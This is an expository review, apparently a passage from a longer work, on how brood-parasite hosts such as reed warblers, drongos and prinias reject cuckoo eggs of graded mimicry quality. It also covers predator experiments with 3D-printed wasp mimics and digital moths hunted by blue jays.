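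### Oriental reed warblers and three grades of egg

Yan, Wang and Liang (2025), in *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, tested a related species, the Oriental reed warbler, in northeast China, where cuckoos parasitise between a third and two-thirds of its nests. The crudest copies were plain white budgerigar eggs, the poor ones were budgerigar eggs painted with black spots, and the best were real eggs from other Oriental reed warblers. Depending on the nest, they added the foreign egg before the host had laid, when it had one egg or when it had several.

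The study summarises the results as odds ratios. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.) Compared with the real warbler eggs, the odds of rejection were 9.21 times higher for spotted budgerigar eggs and 24.53 times higher for plain ones. These ratios mean little without a starting point, which the regression supplies in the form of log-odds, L. The conversion to a probability is

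probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

For a real warbler egg placed before the host has laid, L is −1.33. A spotted budgerigar egg adds 2.22 to this and a plain one adds 3.20.

| Foreign egg | L before laying | Modelled rejection before laying | Actual rejections before laying | Actual rejections, all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real warbler egg | −1.33 | 21% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 |
| Spotted budgerigar egg | 0.89 | 71% | 10 of 12 (83%) | 27 of 37 (73%) |
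| Plain budgerigar egg | 1.87 | 87% | 12 of 12 (100%) | 35 of 37 (95%) |

The model estimates that hosts had a 21% chance of rejecting real eggs at the first stage, and 15% and 12% at the two later stages, but no host in the 30 nests rejected one. If these rates were correct, the chance of seeing no rejections would be only about 1 in 200. With no rejections, the observed odds are zero, and any odds ratio measured against them is infinite. To get a finite ratio, Yan and colleagues ran a Bayesian regression with a strong prior, an assumption that keeps the estimates moderate. The prior raised the estimate for real eggs and lowered the one for plain budgerigar eggs, so the published odds ratios probably understate the contrast, and the raw counts are the better guide. Even so, 30 nests is a small sample, and the true rejection rate for real eggs could be nearly 10%.

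These hosts rejected budgerigar eggs in nests that held none of their own, so they do not need a fresh egg of their own for comparison. They probably rely on a template, either innate or remembered from earlier clutches. They also kept every real warbler egg that appeared before they had laid, so they were not simply removing anything they found in an empty nest.

It is harder to say why the hosts accepted all the real eggs. They may be unable to tell another female's egg from their own, or they may notice a difference but keep the egg because throwing out one of their own by mistake would be worse. Yan and colleagues could not separate these explanations. They also did not test moderately good copies, which are what cuckoos in this region lay. Those eggs often differ from the host's in spotting and depth of colour, so the hosts should reject between zero and 73% of them.

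### Five grades of contrast

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2010), in *Coevolution in Action*, tested intermediate grades on the ashy-throated parrotbill, a small bird of southwestern China. Parrotbill eggs have no spots. Most females lay either white or blue eggs, a few lay pale blue ones, and the local cuckoos lay all three colours. The researchers exchanged one egg in each nest for a real parrotbill egg or a painted plaster model, and scored its contrast with the host's eggs from 1 (a match) to 5 (no resemblance). Adding up their experimental results by grade gives this curve:

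| Contrast with host's eggs | Rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (crudest) | 58 of 63 | 92% |
| 4 | 21 of 24 | 88% |
| 3 | 19 of 24 | 79% |
| 2 | 15 of 24 | 63% |
| 1 (best) | 12 of 62 | 19% |

Someone who had tested only grades 3 to 5 would have seen a gentle decline. A straight line through those three points predicts about 73% at grade 2 and 67% at grade 1. The first prediction is a little high and the second is far off, because most of the fall comes in the last step. (The grades are a ranking, so the last step may also be a bigger change in appearance than the others.)

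Grade 1 includes both real eggs and plaster models. Parrotbills rejected 3 of the 33 real parrotbill eggs that matched their own in colour, but 9 of the 29 matching plaster models, which were as large as cuckoo eggs and about twice the volume of the host's. With samples this small the difference may be partly chance, but a copy can be good in colour and still poor in size. The grade also depends on which nest the egg is placed in. Hosts rejected 28 of 31 real parrotbill eggs of the wrong colour, all of which would have matched the eggs in some other nest nearby.

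### Eggs that differ in the wrong direction

The parrotbills rejected more eggs the less the eggs resembled their own. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Contrasting effects of egg size and appearance on egg recognition and rejection*, expected the same of Oriental reed warblers and found the opposite. They put clay eggs in 404 nests at two river deltas in eastern China. Some eggs were plain pale blue, which they classed as non-mimetic, and the others were light blue-green with dark brown spots, to imitate the warblers' own. The odds that a host rejected a pale blue egg were about half the odds for a spotted one. The result was similar when the researchers also counted eggs that the hosts had pecked but failed to remove.

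Li and colleagues suggest three explanations. The painted spots may have been a bad imitation, adding a visible difference that plain eggs didn't have. Warblers may process spots separately from colour and examine them more closely, since spot patterns can help a bird identify its own eggs. Or the blue eggs may have been the better match in ultraviolet light, which birds can see and people can't.

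Some caution is needed because the researchers used only blue eggs at one of the two sites, although hosts there rejected them at about the same rate as at the other site. Also, in 76 nests that they filmed for eight hours, warblers were about equally likely to peck blue and spotted eggs, though a sample of that size could miss a moderate difference.

The result is even odder compared with that of Yan and colleagues, who studied the same species and found that hosts rejected plain white eggs more often than white eggs with spots. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, hosts rejected plain blue eggs less often than blue-green eggs with spots. Whether a lack of spots makes hosts more likely to reject an egg seems to depend on the egg's background colour.

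Hanley, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Egg discrimination along a gradient of natural variation in eggshell coloration*, tested directly whether the size or the direction of a colour difference matters to hosts. They painted unspotted model eggs along two colour gradients. One ran from blue-green to brown, the range of natural eggshell colours, and the other from green to purple, a range that does not occur in eggs. They put one model egg in each of 82 European blackbird nests and 52 American robin nests. They used a model of bird vision to calculate the colour difference between each painted egg and the host's average egg in just noticeable differences, or JNDs. One JND is the smallest difference the bird could detect in ideal conditions.

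Robins rejected an estimated 78% of eggs that were browner than their own and 0.4% of eggs that were more blue-green. Blackbirds rejected an estimated 87% and 66%, respectively. Neither species showed any pattern of rejection along the green-purple gradient. The direction of the color difference from their own eggs explained the robins' decisions overwhelmingly better than its total size did, and the blackbirds' decisions about four times better.

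The fitted curves make the asymmetry concrete. Let x be the number of JNDs by which an egg is browner than the host's own, with negative values for eggs that are bluer. Each host's chance of rejecting the egg is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − c))),

where c is the colour at which the host rejects half the eggs and k is the steepness of the curve. For robins c is 1.16 and k is about 2.8, so a robin should reject about 91% of eggs that are 2 JNDs browner and almost none that are 2 JNDs bluer. For blackbirds c is −3.84 and k is about 0.44, which gives 93% and 69%. The two eggs are equally unlike the host's, and for a robin one is easy and the other nearly impossible to catch.

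This bias makes sense for robins. Their parasite, the brown-headed cowbird, lays eggs about 4 JNDs browner than theirs, so a robin loses little by ignoring differences in the other direction. Luro, Igic and colleagues (2018) also think robins are biased towards rejecting cowbird eggs in particular, which Stephen Rothstein had doubted. In *Which egg features predict egg rejection responses in American robins?*, they repeated an experiment that Rothstein published in 1982. Both studies used models that changed from robin-like to cowbird-like in colour, spotting and size. Colour predicted rejection best. Rothstein had concluded that an egg must differ in at least two features before robins reject it, but in the combined data spots alone raised rejection from zero, for fully robin-like models, to 68%.

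Other hosts are poor at rejecting other kinds of egg. *Geographical Variation in Egg Rejection by Azure‐Winged Magpies (Cyanopica cyanus) Across China* lists bush warblers, green-backed tits and barn swallows as species that reject brown or reddish eggs less often, while the magpies rejected red and blue eggs about equally. No colour is crude for every host, because an egg is easy to reject if it differs in a way that the host acts on. An experimenter who ranks eggs by overall resemblance may therefore treat an egg as crude when the host finds it hard to reject.

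### How an obvious egg changes the next decision

In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, American robins were more likely to reject a deep blue egg if they had been given a cowbird-like egg the day before. The first eggs also tested how robins respond to crude and good copies. Within a day, robins rejected 21 of 24 cowbird-like eggs (87.5%), the crude copies, and 2 of 21 robin-like eggs (9.5%), the good ones.

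The paper reports odds ratios of 9.19 for this comparison and 1.74 for the later one with deep blue eggs, but these are ratios of rejection rates (87.5% divided by 9.5%, for example). The true odds ratios are about 67 and 4.4.

The obvious egg probably made robins stricter, rather than the robin-like egg making them more tolerant of deep blue eggs. Robins rejected 45% of deep blue eggs within a day after a robin-like egg, and in earlier studies they rejected 42% and 54% without being given any egg beforehand. Xu and colleagues interpret the change as learning, in which a robin that has just rejected one strange egg needs less of a difference to reject another. The experiment doesn't show how long this lasts, and with 43 nests the size of the effect is uncertain. The second test also didn't use a really good copy. The Wicken Fen experiment did, and it showed that hosts can become stricter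 even with good copies, but the warning there was an adult cuckoo at the nest rather than an obvious egg.

### What a crude egg can establish

Crude eggs can show whether a host has any defence at all. In *Brood parasitism and egg recognition in three bunting hosts of the cuckoos*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) put blue clay eggs in the nests of three ground-nesting species in southwestern China, whose own eggs are greyish white with darker markings. Yellow-throated buntings rejected 25 of 28, south rock buntings 32 of 36 and crested buntings all 16. The first two species also rejected most red eggs, 10 of 13 and 14 of 17. Yet brood parasites rarely use these hosts. Over several years, the researchers found one parasitised nest in each species, out of 115, 222 and 25 nests.

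Nobody could have told from such low parasitism alone whether the buntings had a defence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the buntings evolved it when cuckoos parasitised them more often and have kept it since. Reed warblers at Wicken Fen largely stopped rejecting foreign eggs within three decades, so hosts evidently differ in how long they keep a defence after the threat declines.

The bunting study included no good copies, so the buntings might accept them all, as the Oriental reed warblers did, or reject many. It also lacked a control to separate egg recognition from nest cleaning, the habit of removing any odd object from the nest. A bird could reject a blue clay egg for either reason. Yan and colleagues could rule out nest cleaning for their warblers, because birds that removed anything foreign would not have kept all 30 real eggs.

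When a crude egg stays in the nest, the result is also ambiguous. If researchers had tested robins only with blue-green eggs, they would have concluded that robins have no defence. Sometimes the host recognises the egg but can't get rid of it. When Li and colleagues filmed warbler nests, the birds pecked hard at the model egg in about 85% of nests but had rejected it in only 70% by the end of the usual six days. The warblers ejected none of the 24 large models during filming. *Defense behavior of two closely related but geographically distant host species* warns that tests with artificial blue eggs can instead make a host look stricter than it is with real cuckoo eggs.

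A host's failure to reject crude eggs is therefore informative only if it accepted several kinds, in different colours, that it was physically able to remove. Such a host would probably accept good copies too. Rejecting crude eggs is much weaker evidence that a host will reject good copies. Reed warblers in the 1980s and Oriental reed warblers in 2022 both rejected most of the crude eggs and almost none of the best copies.

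## Hosts that still catch near-perfect copies

Reed warblers accept nearly every egg that closely resembles their own, but the fork-tailed drongo, an African songbird, does not. Its parasite, the African cuckoo, is a better mimic than most, and some cuckoo eggs look so much like drongo eggs that people can't identify them until they hatch. In *When perfection isn't enough*, Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) report finding cuckoo eggs in 17.3% of 196 drongo nests in southern Zambia. They estimate that drongos reject more than 90% of cuckoo eggs.

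Drongo eggs vary widely from female to female. The background color ranges from white to reddish brown, and the shell may be plain, speckled or blotched. But each female lays one type of egg all her life, so that type serves as her signature. Cuckoo eggs cover the same range of colors and patterns.

### How close the copies are

Lund and colleagues measured the light that the eggs reflect and used a model of bird vision to estimate how their colours would look to a drongo. The average cuckoo egg differed from the average drongo egg by 0.12 just noticeable differences in colour and 0.56 in brightness, both too small for a drongo to detect. They also photographed the eggs and used image analysis to measure the markings' number, size, position and contrast with the background, and how much of the shell they covered. Markings covered somewhat more of the shell on cuckoo eggs, probably because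 blotched eggs are more common among cuckoos. The eggs did not differ significantly on the other measures of pattern.

The researchers then gave a statistical classifier five of these measurements and had it assign each egg to a species. It correctly classified 65.0% of cuckoo eggs and 67.1% of drongo eggs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A similar analysis of cuckoo finches and tawny-flanked prinias correctly classified 87.2% of the parasite's eggs and 72.7% of the host's.

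If the classifier's scores followed bell curves of equal spread, 66% accuracy would correspond to a d′ of about 0.8. A drongo that judged eggs this way and accepted throwing out 5% of its own would catch only about 20% of cuckoo eggs.

### What drongos reject

Lund and colleagues replaced one egg in each of 114 drongo nests with another drongo's egg, to stand in for a cuckoo's. Where possible they chose an egg that resembled the host's own, because drongos would have rejected almost all randomly chosen eggs, leaving too few acceptances to analyse. Even so, the drongos rejected 76 of the 114 (67%) within four days. Oriental reed warblers had kept every egg from another female. The drongos' strictness did some harm, because in six experiments they threw out one of their own eggs, and in four of those they kept the foreign one.

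The best predictor of the drongos' choices was the overall difference in markings between the foreign egg and the host's own, which combined five measures of pattern. Differences in background colour added nothing to the prediction. No single feature explained the choices well, which makes sense if the useful clue changes from nest to nest. The same foreign egg might have too many spots for one clutch and too little contrast for another.

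The researchers used these experiments to fit a curve that gives the probability of rejection at each distance. They then paired a random cuckoo egg with a random drongo egg 1,000 times and read the probability off the curve. The average predicted rejection rate was 93.7%. To see how much of this came from variation within each species, they repeated the calculation as if every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo laid the average cuckoo egg. The predicted rate fell to 35.9%.

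The 93.7% rejection rate is a prediction based on only 28 cuckoo eggs and a curve that explains about 30% of the variation in the drongos' decisions. At that rate, a cuckoo that lays 20 eggs a year would have 1.26 of them accepted, and because only a fifth of drongo nests survive, she would raise one chick every four years. She would raise about two chicks over a lifetime of eight or nine years, enough to replace their parents only if both survived to breed. Yet African cuckoos are still fairly common. Lund and colleagues suggest that cuckoos from areas with weaker hosts may keep the local population going, but the true rejection rate could also be lower than they estimate. The contrast between 93.7% and 35.9% is more reliable than either figure, since both come from the same eggs and the same curve.

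### Matching the population but not the nest

Over many generations, natural selection favours cuckoos whose eggs drongos accept, so cuckoo eggs come to match drongo eggs across the population. But a cuckoo lays each egg in one nest, whose owner compares it with the signature on her own eggs. The egg's appearance is fixed by then, so an egg that could pass as another drongo's may look obviously wrong in that nest.

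Suppose a host species has k equally common types of egg, each female rejects every type but her own, and the parasite picks nests at random. Hosts will then accept a perfect copy of any one type in 1/k of nests. With four types that is 25%, and better copying can't raise it. If the types are not equally common, hosts accept a perfect copy of a given type in the share of nests that have that type. A parasite does best by copying the most common type, so the defence is strongest when no type is much more common than the rest.

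Common tailorbirds, hosts of the plaintive cuckoo, come close to the case of k = 2. They lay two types of egg. They reject almost every foreign egg that doesn't match their own and accept every one that does, according to Zhang, Santema and colleagues (2023) in *Experimental evidence that cuckoos choose host nests following an egg matching strategy*.

Other hosts make more mistakes. The rufescent prinia has four types of egg, white or blue, each with or without spots. Liang, Yang and Takasu (2017), in *How can distinct egg polymorphism be maintained in the rufescent prinia*, modelled it with illustrative probabilities: a host accepts a matching egg 80% of the time, an egg that differs only in colour or only in spots 10% of the time, and an egg that differs in both 1% of the time. If the four types are equally common, a parasitic egg laid at random has an average chance of

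(0.80 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.01) / 4 ≈ 25%.

If the parasite perfected its copies, so that hosts accepted every matching egg, average acceptance would rise only to about 30%. The same improvement would raise acceptance from 80% to 100% if all the hosts laid the same type of egg.

An egg from another female of the host's own species is already about as good a copy as any parasite could evolve, so testing a host with such eggs can show how well it would cope with better copying. If the host rejects most of these eggs when they are chosen at random, better copying poses little threat to it, unless parasites concentrate on the most common egg type or lay in nests where their eggs match the host's.

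### Varied eggs or fine discrimination

A host can also defend itself by becoming better at noticing small differences. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared the two defences in small Zambian warblers that live side by side. Cuckoo finches parasitise both red-faced cisticolas and tawny-flanked prinias, and a separate line specialises in each host.

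They described every egg by ten measurements of colour, brightness and pattern, put these on a common scale and treated the egg as a point in ten-dimensional space. The average distance between the eggs of different females shows how varied a species' eggs are. To measure discrimination, they swapped one of the host's eggs for an egg from another female in 125 prinia nests and 59 cisticola nests. They then found the distance below which a quarter of the rejected eggs fell. A low value means that small differences are enough to trigger rejection.

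| Measure | Tawny-flanked prinia | Red-faced cisticola |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between females' eggs | 0.651 | 0.381 |
| Smallest difference that triggers rejection | 0.467 | 0.283 |
| Average distance from host's egg to parasite's egg | 0.625 | 0.471 |
| Predicted rejection of parasite's eggs | 49% | 52% |

Prinias lay more varied eggs than cisticolas but discriminate less finely between their own eggs and foreign ones. Spottiswoode and Stevens simulated a cuckoo finch that lays at random, as real ones appear to do. They paired random host eggs with random eggs of the parasite that specialises in that host, 999 times for prinias and 250 times for cisticolas, and used the field experiments to calculate the chance of rejection for each pair. The average chance was nearly the same for both hosts. It helps to explain this that the average parasitic egg is past the point where rejection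 begins by a similar distance in both species, 0.16 for prinias and 0.19 for cisticolas.

The near-tie may be partly luck, because the researchers had only seven real cuckoo finch eggs from cisticola nests and their models explained about a quarter of the variation in each host's decisions. Despite the similar averages, the chances of rejection for individual pairings also differed between the hosts. They were spread fairly evenly from 5% to almost 100% for prinias but never exceeded 80% for cisticolas, which were almost certain to accept some eggs.

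Fine discrimination catches smaller errors, but it should become less useful as the parasite's copies improve, because there are fewer errors to catch and a stricter host is more likely to throw out an odd-looking egg of her own. Variety still works against a perfect copy, though it may do harm in other ways, for example by producing eggs that are poorly camouflaged or badly protected from the sun. A third species, the rattling cisticola, was intermediate in both variety and discrimination. Spottiswoode and Stevens found no parasitism of it at their site and think it may be a former host whose defences defeated the parasite.

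These cases suggest that how well a parasite mimics the host species overall does not reliably predict the host's success at rejecting its eggs. The classifier could tell cuckoo finch eggs from prinia eggs much more easily than African cuckoo eggs from drongo eggs, yet prinias reject an estimated 49% of their parasite's eggs and drongos an estimated 94%. The two studies used different measures of distance, so the size of the gap between the cases is uncertain, but drongos reject more eggs despite facing the better mimic.

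### Consistent clutches and unpredictable combinations

Charles Swynnerton, who studied egg rejection in south-eastern Africa a century ago, proposed that parasites would find it harder to fool hosts whose eggs differed more between females. Later researchers added that hosts should also evolve eggs that look as alike as possible within a clutch. A foreign egg then stands out more, and the host is less likely to reject one of her own, so both misses and false alarms should fall.

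Caves, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*, tested this on 1,942 eggs from 806 clutches of 25 species of African warblers and weavers. They separated the distinctiveness that comes from wide variation in each feature, such as colour or spot size, from the distinctiveness that comes from combining features unpredictably. Suppose a species has four colours and four patterns. If each colour always comes with its own pattern, there are four types of egg. If colour and pattern are independent, there are 16, and hosts that reject every type but their own will accept a perfect copy of one type in 1 nest in 16 instead of 1 in 4.

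Parasitised species had more unpredictable combinations of egg features than unparasitised ones, but not significantly more variation in each feature or more consistent clutches. Among parasitised species, those with more unpredictable combinations had less consistent clutches. Caves and colleagues suggest that the two defences are alternatives, because a host that already catches most parasitic eggs with one gains little from improving the other. The evidence for this is thin. Only 22 species had suitable eggs, and the difference between parasitised and unparasitised species was of borderline statistical significance and disappeared in some checks.

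When a feature varied more between females, clutches also tended to be less consistent, whether or not the species had parasites. The way birds make eggshells may explain this, since a process random enough to make eggs differ between females may also make them differ within a clutch.

The study also found that each feature of red-faced cisticola eggs varies little, but the features combine unpredictably, as they do in prinias. The cisticola therefore relies partly on signatures as well as on fine discrimination, which complicates its comparison with prinias.

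### If the parasite can choose its nest

The figure of 1 nest in k depends on the parasite laying without regard to the match. If it can inspect n randomly chosen nests and lay in a matching one, its chance of finding a match is

1 − (1 − 1/k)^n.

With four types of egg, the chance that a parasite finds a matching nest rises from 25% with one nest to 68% with four and 94% with ten. With 64 types, ten nests give only a 15% chance, so enough variety gives a host some protection even from a parasite that chooses among nests.

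Researchers dispute whether cuckoos choose nests with eggs that match their own. Zhang and colleagues studied Daurian redstarts in northeastern China, where females lay either blue or pink eggs and common cuckoos lay pale blue ones. Redstarts with pink eggs reject cuckoo eggs much more often than those with blue eggs. The researchers put two dummy nests, one with blue eggs and one with pink, next to each of 134 active nests. Cuckoos laid in 22 of these groups of three, and 20 of the 22 eggs were in blue clutches.

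Wang and Liang (2023), in *Random egg laying in host nests, rather than egg-matching, explains patterns*, objected that redstarts might have thrown cuckoo eggs out of pink clutches before anyone checked. They also noted that common cuckoos often take only 3 to 10 seconds to lay, and sometimes lay in empty nests, where there are no eggs to match. Zhang, Santema and colleagues (2023), replying in *Differences in the costs and benefits of choosiness may explain variation*, counted only the dummy nests, which had no owners to remove eggs, and found that cuckoos had laid in 11 blue clutches and 1 pink one.

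That answers the objection about missing eggs, at least for this population. But the numbers are small, and the researchers estimated that only 10 to 15 cuckoos used the area, so a few females could account for much of the pattern. They filmed cuckoos at two of the groups. Both birds visited more than one nest before laying, though one then chose a pink clutch.

Zhang and colleagues expect cuckoos to choose nests with matching eggs where host eggs fall into clearly different types, nests are close together and hosts don't attack. Redstarts meet all three conditions. A cuckoo that lays in redstart nests doesn't need to know what her own eggs look like, since an inherited preference for blue clutches would be enough. Antonov, Stokke and colleagues (2012) point out in *Are Cuckoos Maximizing Egg Mimicry by Selecting Host Individuals* that she would need to know her own egg type where host eggs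 vary continuously. They studied marsh warblers, whose eggs vary in this way, and found no sign that cuckoos chose the better matches. Plaintive cuckoos don't seem to choose matching tailorbird nests either, although they would gain a great deal by doing so.

### If the parasite can see the signature before making the copy

A cuckoo that looks into a nest can see the signature, but she can't change the egg she is about to lay, so looking helps her only if she can go to a better-matching nest. A parasite that could read the signature first and then make an egg to fit would defeat this defence, because it could produce a good match in every nest, however many types there were. Hosts would then have only fine discrimination to catch any remaining errors.

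Spottiswoode and colleagues (2022) showed in *Genetic architecture facilitates then constrains adaptation in a host-parasite coevolutionary arms race* that cuckoo finch daughters inherit the appearance of their eggs from their mothers alone. This protects a line's mimicry from the genes of a father raised by a different host, but it also prevents the line from combining both parents' genes into new egg types. Hosts may therefore be able to produce new egg signatures faster than cuckoo finches can copy them. Cuckoo finches could get round this, according to ScienceBlog's *Scientists crack egg forging evolutionary puzzle*, by depending more on young hosts that have not yet learned their own signatures.

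An egg signature also protects a host only if the host uses it to recognize and reject foreign eggs. Barn swallow eggs are more alike within a female's clutch than between females, but *A machine learning approach to facilitate parasitic egg identification* notes that barn swallows have failed to reject other swallows' eggs in experiments.

### If the host loses its variety

Variety can persist because rare types of egg have the advantage. In the model by Liang and colleagues, where parasites lay at random in 5% of nests, the four types settled at equal frequencies if mutations were common enough. With fewer mutations, the types rose and fell in cycles of about 100 generations. When mutations were extremely rare, one type could dominate for a long time before another replaced it, and during that time a parasite that copied the dominant type would have matched the eggs in most nests. Real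 signatures can change quickly. Discover reports that Spottiswoode and Stevens compared recent prinia and cuckoo finch eggs with museum eggs collected 20 to 30 years earlier, and found that both species' eggs had changed colour.

If the parasites disappear, the variety between different females' eggs may disappear too. People introduced the village weaver, an African host of the diederik cuckoo, to two islands that have no parasites with mimetic eggs. It reached Hispaniola more than 200 years ago (over 100 generations) and Mauritius in 1886 (about 60 generations). On both islands, eggs have become more alike between females and less alike within clutches.

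Lahti (2006), in *Persistence of egg recognition in the absence of cuckoo brood parasitism*, tested whether the island weavers had also become worse at recognising foreign eggs. He put eggs from other nests into weaver nests on both islands and in the African regions the birds came from. Because the island eggs no longer differed much from one another, he added unusual local eggs, painted some to resemble African colours and brought others from South Africa. He then compared birds for which the foreign egg differed by the same amount from the most similar egg in their own clutch.

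Island weavers rejected fewer foreign eggs overall, but Lahti found no significant decline in their ability to recognise an egg that differed by a given amount. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes*, likewise found that an introduced population of another cuckoo host, the red-billed leiothrix, had changed in egg colour but not in rejection behaviour. Someone who tested the island weavers only with very different eggs could have concluded that their defence was intact, even though a parasite that copied the local eggs would now match the eggs in many more nests.

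## Predators tested on artificial prey of graded quality

Most egg experiments compare only a few grades of copy. The one on ashy-throated parrotbills used five, and most of the fall in rejection came between the last two. Researchers need prey of many grades, including mimics better than any that have evolved, to find where a predator's discrimination fails. One team made such a series by printing insects partway between a fly and a wasp. Another let digital moths breed according to how well they escaped blue jays, so the quality of the prey changed as the birds hunted.

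### A series from fly to wasp

Some hoverflies imitate wasps almost perfectly and others look like ordinary flies, but living species don't form an even series. In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) created an even series of artificial insects. They photographed dead insects from 36 angles, built a three-dimensional image of each, blended flies with a common wasp in fixed proportions, and printed the blends in coloured plastic. A 25% mimic is a quarter of the way from fly to wasp in shape, colour, pattern and size.

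Three series of blends all ended at the same wasp. One began with a fly that doesn't mimic wasps, one with a moderate hoverfly mimic, and one with a good hoverfly mimic. To people, the best blends look considerably more like the wasp than any living hoverfly does.

The first predators were wild great tits in a wood near Cambridge. The researchers set out dishes with opaque lids and fixed a printed insect to each lid. Dishes with plain flies held a mealworm, and dishes with wasps held nothing. On the first day, flies made up 47% of the first 15 dishes the birds opened at each feeder, about what would be expected by chance. After three weeks, they made up 88%. The researchers then put 17 wasps, 10 of the familiar flies and 22 mimics of various grades at each feeder. All the mimic dishes held mealworms.

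A bird that can tell a mimic from a wasp should open the mimic's dish first, so the order of opening measured avoidance. That order settled after about ten days. The tits opened the wasps' dishes significantly later than those of every kind of mimic, even the 75% mimics, which they opened later than mimics at 50% or below.

Taylor and colleagues argue that wild birds may spare a poor mimic more from low motivation than from an inability to see the difference. The tits in their experiment had little reason for caution, since opening a wasp's dish only wasted a moment, whereas a real wasp can sting. In *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, Pike and Burman (2023) asked people to tell artificial mimics from originals, and gave those who "attacked" an original either a mild electric shock or a harmless vibration. The results agreed with the prediction that poorer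 mimics can survive when attacking an original hurts more.

The tits also became less selective when the mimics were harder to tell from wasps. In a second experiment, Taylor and colleagues made artificial prey by blending two wasp species and by exaggerating the differences between them. At first the birds opened plain flies before other prey, as they had learned to do, but this preference weakened over about ten days. By the end, they distinguished the plain fly from the common wasp less sharply than the tits in the first experiment had, although both experiments included these two insects. The researchers suspect that the new mimics were so hard to tell from wasps that the birds put less effort into trying.

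The experiments took place in different winters with partly different birds, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that a predator's success against crude prey depends partly on the other prey it has encountered. American robins became stricter after seeing an obviously foreign egg, whereas the difficult mimics here may have made the birds less strict.

### Which features the birds used

To find out which features matter, Taylor and colleagues also made insects in which shape, colour, pattern and size varied separately rather than blending all at once. Each feature was fly-like, wasp-like or halfway between, and the researchers used 31 combinations. They trained newly hatched chickens to expect a mealworm under flies and nothing under wasps, then showed them one insect at a time.

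The chicks opened every dish, so the measure was how long they hesitated. The median was 0.86 seconds for flies and 1.28 seconds for wasps. Colour had the largest effect, and chicks hesitated longer when an insect's colour was more like a wasp's. Size had the second largest, although the fly was only 2 millimetres longer than the wasp, and pattern and shape had weaker effects. A chick should therefore hesitate little more for an insect with a wasp's shape and pattern but a fly's colour and size than it would for a fly, even though that insect matches the wasp on two of the four features.

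These results come from the more discerning chicks. The researchers excluded 12 chicks that failed to learn the difference between flies and wasps, and 14 of 105 test sessions because the chicks hardly hesitated at wasps. Less discerning chicks would presumably have attacked mimics more often, because they would have been readier to attack wasps too.

### What the middle of the curve reveals

The researchers next showed praying mantises, jumping spiders and crab spiders the series of printed insects, from plain fly to wasp. These predators were difficult to train with a separate food reward, so the researchers prodded them with a printed wasp to make wasps unpleasant. Crab spiders ignored the printed insects until a motor made the insects move, according to Taylor, Davidson and colleagues in *How 3D-Printed Insects, Curious Birds and Clever Spiders Helped Us Map*.

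| Predator | Measure of avoidance | Lowest grade of mimic that it avoided about as much as a wasp |
|---|---|---|
| Great tit | How late it opened the dish | None; it still preferred 75% mimics to wasps |
| Jumping spider | How seldom it turned towards, approached or attacked the insect | 75% |
| Praying mantis | How long it waited before attacking | 50% |
| Crab spider | How seldom it approached or attacked the insect | 50%, though the trend was less clear |

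All four predators distinguished the plain fly from the wasp. A test using only those two extremes would have grouped the predators together, even though a 50% mimic would be fairly safe from a mantis and at risk from a great tit. Linear interpolation between the extremes would give a 50% mimic about half of a wasp's protection. Against mantises, it got roughly the full protection of a wasp, and most of the increase came between the 25% and 50% mimics.

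An S-shaped curve like the one that fitted robins' egg rejection shows why the extremes reveal so little. Let x be an insect's resemblance to a wasp in percent, and suppose that a predator attacks this share of insects:

1 / (1 + e^(0.2(x − c))),

where c is the resemblance at which it attacks half of them. Take two imaginary predators that differ only in c.

| Predator | Plain fly (0%) | 50% mimic | 75% mimic | Wasp (100%) |
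|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily fooled (c = 35) | 99.9% | 5% | under 0.1% | almost 0% |
| Discerning (c = 85) | almost 100% | 99.9% | 88% | 5% |

With 20 trials at each extreme, a researcher could not reliably tell these predators apart. A few trials with 50% mimics would be enough to distinguish them. The intermediate trials are informative because they fall where the two curves differ. Nobody knows that range in advance, which is a reason to test several grades.

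The comparison between real predators needs more caution. The tits were looking for food and suffered little from a mistake, while the mantises and spiders had learned that wasps meant a prod, so the invertebrates may have been more careful. Differences in eyesight are another plausible reason, since mantises, for example, have limited colour vision and chicks relied most on colour. The samples were also small. Only eight mantises took part, and each saw every grade once in the final tests, so the tests could have missed a moderate difference in how they responded to the 50% mimic and the wasp. Equal steps in percentage may also not look equal to a predator, because the percentages describe how the researchers blended the insects.

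Testing every grade becomes impractical when several features vary at once. The University of Bristol's *New research demonstrates how the best camouflage can be found* describes a machine-learning system that uses a modest amount of data from human observers to predict how quickly people will find millions of different patterns. These predictions could be used to estimate the response curve between the patterns that people have searched for. Researchers would still need to test predictions for camouflage much better than any in the data.

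### Moths that bred when jays missed them

In the experiments with printed insects, the researchers decided how many mimics of each grade a predator met. In nature, a predator's hunting changes the mixture, because the prey it catches leave no more offspring. Bond and Kamil (2002), in *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, reproduced this process with four hand-reared blue jays, which in the wild eat moths that rest on tree trunks. These moths blend into the bark rather than imitate another animal, but the jay's task is similar because it must tell a moth from the background.

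The digital moths were small grey triangles on a speckled grey screen. Each had a string of digital genes that determined its wing pattern, brightness and contrast. Every generation took one day:

1. Each of the 200 moths appeared once, to one of the jays. Half of all the screens contained no moth.
2. A jay that found a moth pecked it and received a food pellet. A jay that found nothing pecked a green circle to move on.
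3. A program then chose parents for the next generation. A moth that the jay had overlooked was 2.5 times as likely to become a parent as the average moth that a jay had found. Among those the jays had found, the moths that took longest to find had a small advantage.
4. The program combined the genes of two parents, added random mutations, and repeated this until it had 200 offspring.
5. The offspring replaced the entire old population, and the jays hunted them the next day.

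Bond and Kamil ran this loop for 100 generations, three times, each time from the same starting population. They measured each moth's crypticity, which is how closely its mixture of grey tones matched the background's. Across the three runs, the jays responded correctly on 92% of trials with the least cryptic moths, 89% with the middle group and 76% with the most cryptic.

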